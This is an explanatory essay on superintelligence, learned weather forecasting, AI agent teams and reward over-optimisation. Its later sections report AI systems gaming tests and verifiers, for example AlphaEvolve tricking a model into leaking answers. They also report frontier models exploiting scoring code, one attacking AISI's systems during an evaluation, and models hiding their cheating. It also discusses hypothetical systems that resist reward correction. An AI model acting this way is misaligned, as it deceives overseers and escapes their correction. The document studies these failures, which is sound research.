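In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or group in many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. Faster hardware moves a model towards the speed kind, running more copies moves it towards the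 collective kind, and training that lets it solve harder problems moves it towards the quality kind.

AISafety.info applies these ideas to corporations, which come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than today's organisations. A corporation can sell coffee in thousands of places at once because the work divides into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could play great chess at a second per move, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

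A 1999 chess game tested, on a small scale, whether groups beat individuals at everything. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played online against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part, and they had a day to vote on each move. Four strong young players suggested moves, and anyone could argue about them on public forums. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

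The World lost even though it could search more variations than one person and check them more often. One game is weak evidence, however, and this one stayed close for a long time. Most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov quickly on their own, so the group played far above the level of its average member, though it didn't beat the best individual. Voting probably held it back, because a brilliant move that one expert found after a night of analysis would be played only if thousands of weaker players recognised it.

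### Are corporations superintelligent?

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page disputes the argument that corporations, which pursue goals and do intellectual work that no individual could, are already superintelligent. An ordinary player can't find a better move than a modern chess program's by looking at the board, so the player should assume that a surprising move by the program is good. Corporations don't deserve the same trust, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake, because many outsiders had recognised the mistake for years.

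According to a reply on the same page, efficiency of this kind is relative, so a corporation could fall short of the best human institutions and still be a useful example of a powerful agent that people try to control. The test is also stricter than the usual meaning of "superhuman". KataGo beats Go professionals but would also fail the test, because people who know about its weakness with rings of stones can see it making a mistake. Corporations are superhuman at work that can be divided into pieces one person can handle, but a decision that can't be divided is usually only as good as the few people who make it.

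### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good case for comparing a trained system with an organisation, because organisations have done it for decades and anyone can check the results. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations of motion to predict how it will change. Small errors in that estimate grow over time, so the centre runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. The differences between them indicate how uncertain the forecast is.

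A learned model also starts from the analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the next state, and gradient descent reduces the error. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own predictions as input, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. ECMWF put its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July.

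AIFS now forecasts most weather variables better than IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which gives half a day to a day of extra warning. The 2026 version, AIFS v2, also predicts wave heights with about 10 per cent less error, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. The ensemble version runs on one GPU in less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, whereas a physics-based ensemble needs a supercomputer.

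AIFS is worse than IFS at predicting how strong tropical cyclones will be, although it is better at predicting where they will go. Its grid is also coarser, with squares about 31 kilometres across, compared with 9 for IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the physics model as "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the oceans and land.

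### Why squared error blurs a forecast

The weakness with storms comes partly from the training objective. Suppose that a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. The town it hits will have winds of 100 km/h, and the other will have 20. A forecaster who picks a town will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 80 in both towns the other half. A forecaster who predicts 60 for both towns will always be wrong by 40. Their average squared errors are

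one town at 100, the other at 20: 0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 80² = 3,200

both towns at 60: 40² = 1,600

A network that minimises squared error therefore predicts 60 for both towns, which describes a weak, wide storm that will certainly not occur. As in the rainfall example, the mean scores best even when it is an impossible outcome. On real weather maps, this produces smooth patterns with weak peaks, which Lang and Magnusson describe as typical of the first generation of learned models.

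Making a forecast less blurry can increase its error. The single forecast from AIFS v2 is less smooth than its predecessor's, and its squared errors are slightly larger as a result. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still consider it more useful.

A better solution is to train a network to produce an ensemble and to score the whole ensemble at once. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this. For a large ensemble it equals

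average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

and lower is better. The first part penalises members for being wrong, and the second gives credit for variety. In one of the two towns, where the wind will be either 100 or 20, different ensembles score as follows.

| Members' forecasts for the town | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 40 |
| All 100 | 40 |
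| Half 100, half 20 | 20 |
| Half 120, half 0 | 30 |

The ensemble that matches the true probabilities scores best, and ensembles with too little or too much variety score worse. Google DeepMind trained its WeatherNext 2 model on a version of this score. Its earlier model, GenCast, produces varied forecasts by a different method, diffusion, which refines random noise into a possible state of the weather.

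### Forecasting record heat

The choice of objective also explains a disagreement about extreme weather. In a global comparison published in 2026, Zhang and others found that learned models underestimated record heat, cold and wind compared with ECMWF's physics model. The networks in the comparison had been trained to predict averages, but Zhang and others concluded that learned models have trouble with weather beyond anything in their training data. In the two-town example, the forecast of 60 is the best possible forecast of the average, but it is always 40 too low when checked only in the town that the storm hit.

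*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had predicted, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. Weather services usually correct the physics model's output statistically before they use it. The corrected ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of records, but it also predicted too many. On the Brier score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, WeatherNext 2 did 24 per cent better than the raw IFS ensemble at predicting records three days ahead, and the corrected ensemble did 14 per cent better than the raw one.

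*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for four learned ensembles, which beat IFS on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. Their advantage on heat grew as temperatures went further past the old record, partly because IFS predicted too many extreme records, but their advantage on wind shrank as the margin grew. Both studies cover only one year, and *Beyond the record* also shows that the ranking of two models can reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather they are scored against. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that studies reach conflicting conclusions while using different data, measures and definitions of an extreme.

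### Networks and human hurricane forecasters

In hurricane forecasting, learned systems can be compared with human experts as well as with physics models. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many models before issuing an official forecast. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast predicted storm tracks more accurately than every model except Google DeepMind's, which was slightly better up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat the official forecast from two to five days ahead, although the official forecasts set accuracy records that year.

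The gap was larger in 2026. By early September, DeepMind's five-day forecasts had errors up to 30 per cent smaller than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The centre had reduced its own errors at that range by 60 to 70 per cent over 20 years. At the same rate, a further 30 per cent reduction would take six to eight years. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

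Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the design behind DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, also predicted the locations of 90 per cent of the 2025 storms they studied better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that used to take about a decade.

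Human forecasters have kept up better on storm intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, official intensity forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's, and human forecasters were better than the models at predicting which storms would strengthen rapidly. As of September 2026, official intensity forecasts were still about as accurate as DeepMind's, and a program that combines and corrects several models was more accurate than both.

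Track error also doesn't measure consistency between successive forecasts, which the centre cares about. Officials planning an evacuation need forecasts that don't swing back and forth every six hours, so the centre deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. The official forecast might have come first on a measure that counted both accuracy and consistency.

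The official forecast also relies partly on AI. The centre began using AI models in June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its combined forecasts in 2026. Dan Brown, who runs its forecasting operations, told AFP that specialists decide which models suit each storm and use live aircraft and satellite data to work out its current structure (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

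### What the networks take from the institutions

The networks learned from data that the older organisations produced. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, as *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes. ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, made by combining decades of observations with a physics model that fills in the gaps. The learned models also need a new analysis for each forecast, which usually comes from a physics-based system too.

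In a 2026 upgrade, ECMWF improved the physics model that produces its analysis. In tests, the existing AIFS became less accurate when it started from the new analysis, and its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. Clare and colleagues describe how the centre recovered most of the lost accuracy by training AIFS v2 partly on several months of trial data from the new system. Some errors in the Arctic remained, probably because the trial data included little winter weather over sea ice.

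*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that ECMWF researchers are also developing, which forecasts directly from observations. If the network succeeds, forecasters may no longer need the physics-based analysis, but somebody will still have to run the satellites, buoys and weather stations. ECMWF says it aims "to combine strengths" rather than replace physics-based modelling.

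### Teams of AI agents

The forecasting networks took over one organisation's central calculation. Developers can also imitate an organisation's structure by giving several AI agents different roles and a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared such teams with single agents that used the same model.

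The researchers set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies. In each, a team of agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. Another AI model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value, using a rubric from consulting competitions. It also graded them for ethics on the same scale, using eight criteria adapted from the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. The ethics score therefore measures how well the agents followed their developer's specification, not ethics in general.

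The other two tasks were software projects that a computer could score directly. One was a news recommender, scored on total views and on the share of misinformation it recommended. The other was a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, scored on cost and on missed cases. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing more sepsis cases.

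Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In one consulting project, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and had found that poorer households and some minorities paid it the most in fees and extended repayments. A single agent refused to help target them and suggested fairer products, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, along with paperwork to defend the policy to regulators. The plan scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

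Refusals like this one explain only part of the difference. Across the consulting projects, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 7-point ethics scale. After Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also rated the teams' work as less ethical.

The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was part of the cause. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended to consider only that job, while a single agent had to think about the whole proposal. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. Reviewers often approved work without comparing it with their own. A human organisation can fail in the same ways, even if most of its members mean well.

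The results depend heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news recommender task. The teams' business advantage also shrank in the consulting and sepsis tasks. In consulting, it fell from 0.55 to 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1. This suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from doing things a single agent wouldn't do, rather than from better ideas. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap, and with GPT-5-mini the teams were less effective than single agents because they often failed to send emails in the right format.

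Shen and colleagues also chose tasks where ethics and profit conflict, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. No client carried out the consulting proposals, so their business scores are also a proxy. The study is good evidence that a team can behave differently from the agents in it, but weaker evidence that teams of AI agents are generally more effective than single agents.

### Producing an organisation's output and replacing it

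Suppose a research company gives its AI agents tasks that would each take a person a few hours, and the agents complete half of them without help. They may be unable to do half of the company's research without its researchers, because people chose which tasks to hand over and a research project consists of many tasks that depend on one another. If five tasks have to succeed in a row and each has an independent 50 per cent chance, an unaided agent will finish all five about 3 per cent of the time. A researcher who checks each result and steps in after a failure can finish the project anyway, and may do so much faster than without the agents.

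A system can therefore produce most of an organisation's output before it can replace the organisation. A weather network can produce a better forecast than the centre that supplied its data, but it can't launch a new satellite or decide whether to give up a little accuracy for a steadier forecast. To replace the research company's staff, agents would also have to choose which problems to work on and notice when a result was wrong.

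## When the score rises and the intended result does not

With enough optimisation, a proxy score can keep rising while the intended result stops improving or gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure can work well on ordinary outputs and fail on the unusual ones that optimisation finds. Suppose that the quality of an answer is L × (8 − L), where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality is 7 at 100 words and 15 at 300, and peaks at 16 with 400 words. A reward model trained only on answers of 100 to 300 words will learn that longer is better. This is true in that range, so choosing the highest-scoring answer there works well. But a language model trained on the score will keep lengthening its answers past 400 words, and quality will fall, reaching 0 at 800 words.

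Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had seen trained models write very long answers where people wanted short ones. Random error in the scores does less harm. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any rise in the score is then real, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is typically 2 points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but more optimisation still produces better answers. True quality falls only if the errors have a different distribution or the score is systematically wrong, as it is with length.

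### True reward and distance from the starting model

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how much optimisation a reward model can take before true quality falls. To measure how far a model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to an output y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to it. The average is over the trained model's outputs, and the logarithm is natural. Two identical models have a divergence of 0. If the starting model picks equally among eight answers and the trained model always gives the same one of them, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of the divergence, d, which is about 1.4 in this example.

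The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the parameters of the model that writes the answers, but it changes which answers people see, so the selected answers also have a KL divergence from the model's original output. Gao and colleagues calculate this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper limit on the divergence.

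Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people, and its score counted as the true reward. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each of the smaller ones and tracked the true reward. It rose at first and later fell, following the curves

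best-of-n selection: true reward = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b log d)

where the starting model scores 0. The number a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how soon it turns down. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, best-of-n selection reaches its highest true reward, 2.5, at d = 5. At d = 10 the true reward is back to 0. The chosen answers are then no better than the starting model's, although the reward model scores them far higher.

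With these numbers, nobody would ever see the true reward fall, because reaching d = 5 takes about 200 billion answers to each question. With b = 0.25, however, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. Whether over-optimisation is a practical problem therefore depends on b, which was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

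Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to achieve the same effect, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the true reward at a given distance. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

### What later work confirms and revises

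The rise and fall also appear in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods well, but that a best-of-n curve fits about equally well. The general shape is therefore more certain than the exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

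Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model, in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A system learns about these rewards only from M comparisons between answers. Its gain over the starting model is then at most about

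σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller of the two, the limit grows in proportion to √K, which is d, and this matches the early part of the curves from 2022. Once K passes log(pM), more optimisation can't raise the limit.

For example, with 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(pM) is about 6.9. Best-of-n selection reaches that value at about 2,700 answers. Doubling log(pM) would take a thousand times as many comparisons but raise the largest possible gain by only 41 per cent.

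Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with reward models that learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of people. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward, log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in M explained 57 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish steeply, but it is weaker evidence for the square root specifically. The theoretical limit levels off instead of falling, so it explains the rise in true reward better than the fall.

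The researchers in these experiments could find the peak because they knew the true reward, which developers usually don't. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The successful prediction for 60,000 answers shows that the point can sometimes be located in advance, at least in a laboratory. But Gao and colleagues expected their curves to fail for models that can actively manipulate the measure, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

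### Programs that exploited their verifiers

Optimisation can also find faults in a hand-written verifier. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs scored well by exploiting loopholes in the set-up.

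One cause was a verifier that tested a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function −sin²(1000πx) is zero at these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes.

Another experiment asked AlphaEvolve to write a program that identifies hidden mathematical functions. The program could pay to question a cheap language model that knew each function and had been told not to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the model sometimes revealed the function in its reply, as in "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". After that, the best programs were the ones that tricked the model fastest. Georgiev and colleagues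 stopped the leak by restricting the model to yes or no answers, but those answers were often wrong.

A verifier can also measure less than its designer intended. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to cover an n-by-n grid with the fewest rectangular tiles so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. AlphaEvolve was instructed to find a method that worked for every n, but the verifier scored the method only where n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all perfect squares, including the 2,112 tiles needed when n is 2025, but its results for other sizes were uneven. The instruction to handle every n had little effect because results for other sizes didn't change the score.

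Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have had similar experiences. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that falls at every step of a process for simplifying geometric shapes. The first few runs produced quantities that used a count of the objects created so far, so they changed steadily whether or not the shape was getting simpler. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user recalls that often, when AlphaEvolve seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The AlphaEvolve team now runs a second AI agent to look for common loopholes before a search begins.

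Faulty verifiers also reject correct work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task whose correct answer was 0.664799. The verifier checked for 0.664815, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly received no reward. If enough tasks have such errors, training teaches a system to guess what the verifier will accept instead of working out the answer.

### How often current models cheat

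The models of 2022 may have been too weak to manipulate their tests, but later ones do it regularly. In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR found that the models knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked.

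The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skill by having them find a hidden code within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in these tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. During that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. Overall, more capable models didn't cheat more or less often than others. AISI takes this to mean that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

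A public tracker from the security company Gray Swan supports this view, because its results vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9 per cent of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

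Developers can evidently train models that cheat rarely, but even a low rate adds up. An agent with 100 opportunities to cheat and a 0.8 per cent chance of taking each one has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Goodhart's law also applies to the tracker. If developers train their models on similar scenarios, the published rates could fall faster than cheating does in ordinary work.

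### When a system learns a different goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal when nothing is wrong with the score. For example, the policy that learned to play move B because B won 60 per cent of its games will keep playing B even if the rules change after training so that B always loses. Training rewarded wins, but the policy learned only to play B, which led to the same moves as trying to win under the old rules.

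Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a general version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the policy-gradient formula, the reward determines how much the parameters change. The policy needn't receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it. Training strengthens whatever internal process led to a rewarded action, and that process may have nothing to do with wanting reward. A person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasurable and avoid it for that reason, to protect what they care about now. Similarly, a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish might keep collecting rubbish instead of seizing control of its reward signal.

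*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers networks that do pursue goals. It calls a network an optimiser if the network searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search, but gradient descent might also produce a network that has learned to search. Gradient descent favours networks whose behaviour scores well in training, so a network's internal objective can differ from the training objective if it still leads to that behaviour. Human evolution is the usual comparison. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people want food, company and sex, and many use contraception.

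Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network whose objective differs from the training objective and which understands that it is in training. Such a network might perform well only to avoid having its objective changed, then behave differently once training ended. This was a theoretical possibility in 2019. Maier and colleagues cite later research that found simple optimisation procedures inside trained networks, but these procedures fall far short of making plans about the world.

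The evidence is clearer that trained systems can pursue the wrong goal skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but usually ran to the end and ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and running to the right earned the same score in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

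Maier and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition. A network trained to recognise insects may fail when the background is unusual, because the insects in its training photographs were nearly always on leaves. They also argue that no trained model satisfies its objective exactly, since its data is finite, its size is limited and its optimisation is imperfect. That is true, but most such errors are harmless. A Go program that sometimes plays the second-best move still wins. The CoinRun failure is more worrying because the agent kept its skills and used them for something else.

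Cheating learned in one setting can also spread to others. Fox News' *When AI cheats* describes research by Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on puzzles during training and then began to behave badly elsewhere, such as by telling a user that drinking a little bleach was no great problem. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar test with 8,993 artificial tasks. Models that learned to cheat where it did little harm went on to cheat much more on other tasks.

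Turner's argument shows that a system needn't aim at its reward, but it still might. If training includes thousands of tasks with different tests, the most reliable way to earn rewards could be to find out how each test works and pass it. The models that probed AISI's evaluation software for solutions behaved as if they had learned something like this, but they may equally have learned to finish a task by any means available. Both goals produce the same behaviour in these evaluations, much as "get the coin" and "run to the right" did.

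### Checking work that people couldn't have done

People can usually catch these failures when they could have done the work themselves. If a program returns a shorter route to a town, anyone who knows the roads can see whether it goes through a lake. When a result goes beyond human ability, a brilliant solution and an exploited loophole may look equally strange. Experts thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake when it was a good move, and they could just as easily make the opposite error.

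As the existing record improves, an apparent improvement on it becomes more likely to be false. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 beats the record and the verifier wrongly accepts one in 200 as beating it. Five out of six apparent records are then false. If the record improves until real advances are ten times rarer, 50 out of 51 are false, even though the verifier's error rate is the same.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's more capable models had become better at finding and exploiting flaws in their tasks. It also points out that nobody can realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complicated code written by a better programmer. Much simpler behaviour can also fool human judges. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

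Asking the system whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning helps in some cases, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. Others discussed the rules and broke them anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

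Training on outcomes can make a model's reasoning less informative. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, rewarded a small language model for correct answers on 40 kinds of task. They tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting it short at different points and checking whether the answer changed. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and compared this with its answer when it could also see the question. Accuracy improved, but the model came to depend less on its reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for the second model in 17. Adding rewards for useful reasoning largely fixed this without lowering accuracy, so the problem came from rewarding only correct answers.

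A wrong goal is even harder to detect than a faulty score. In CoinRun, the system behaved perfectly on the training levels, and its wrong goal became apparent only when researchers moved the coin. They knew where to move it because they understood the game. When a system designs drugs or runs a company better than any person, people may not know what change in circumstances would show whether it has learned the intended goal, or be able to tell from its actions which goal it is following.

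### Correcting the reward with user feedback

Silver and Sutton accept that designers will sometimes choose the wrong reward. They rely on users to correct it through the adjustable network they suggest for goals such as fitness. A small amount of feedback could then guide a great deal of learning. In the familiar example of a system that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources, they argue that feedback from concerned people could change the reward long before that happened. They compare this with the way people revise the targets they set for one another when they see somebody gaming those targets.

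The curves for over-optimisation give this idea some support. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, and training a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, adds b × d × log k to the true reward. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a total distance d of 6, a single round ends with a true reward of about 0.6, and four rounds end with about 4.8. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two, and the 2026 survey notes that the gains from repeated retraining shrink.

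The calculation also assumes that the new feedback is accurate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If a system is ultimately rewarded for user satisfaction, it can increase its reward by misleading or manipulating the user as well as by helping. A fitness coach that tells users they are doing well when they aren't may get better ratings than one that tells the truth. When a weak system behaves badly, developers can notice, change the reward and retrain it. Byrnes expects this to stop working once a system is capable enough to hide its behaviour or prevent the correction. A system whose goal was to make paperclips, for example, would have a reason to stop people from changing its reward, because it would make fewer paperclips afterwards.

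On Turner's argument, a system trained on user satisfaction may not pursue satisfaction at all, but it would then pursue some other goal that nobody chose, which is hardly more reassuring. How well Silver and Sutton's proposal works depends on what users can find out for themselves. A runner will notice within weeks if a coach's advice isn't working, but someone who takes advice about a pension may give it top marks for 30 years before discovering that it was bad. AISI's results also suggest that developers can't rely on the system to report when something has gone wrong.

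### What exact verifiers can and can't settle

An exact verifier avoids much of this trouble. If the score always equals the true reward, b is zero in the best-of-n formula, and more optimisation never lowers the true reward. A correct proof checker comes close to this because it accepts only valid proofs. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but only in fields that have one, such as mathematics, algorithms and code. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark built around problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions a fixed program can check.

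Exact verifiers can also check what less exact ones can't. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. A good score on many prime numbers couldn't prove that a construction worked for infinitely many. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a general proof and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard to formalise this way, so the mathematicians had to check them by hand.

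A proof checker confirms only that the formal statement has been proved, and that statement may not express what the mathematician had in mind. Any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, for example, because there aren't any. A mistake in writing down a problem can therefore produce a correct proof of a statement that applies to nothing. But people have to check only the statement, which might be ten lines long, and can leave a proof of several hundred pages to the computer. Constructions like AlphaEvolve's require more human work. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret the results and supply the arguments that turn them into theorems.

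No verifier can establish that an objective is worth pursuing. If you flip the sign of a chess program's reward, training will make it an expert at losing. It might surpass people at losing by as much as AlphaZero surpasses them at winning, because training works the same way for either objective. Similarly, a recommender that gets more views than any human editor could is good at getting views, but people still have to decide whether they want more of them. The teams of Claude agents that outdid single agents on business goals did so partly by proposing things that the single agents refused to do.

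A system can be capable enough to recognise a bad objective and still pursue it. Many current models can recognise the problem. The models METR tested could explain that users didn't want them to cheat, but they cheated anyway.
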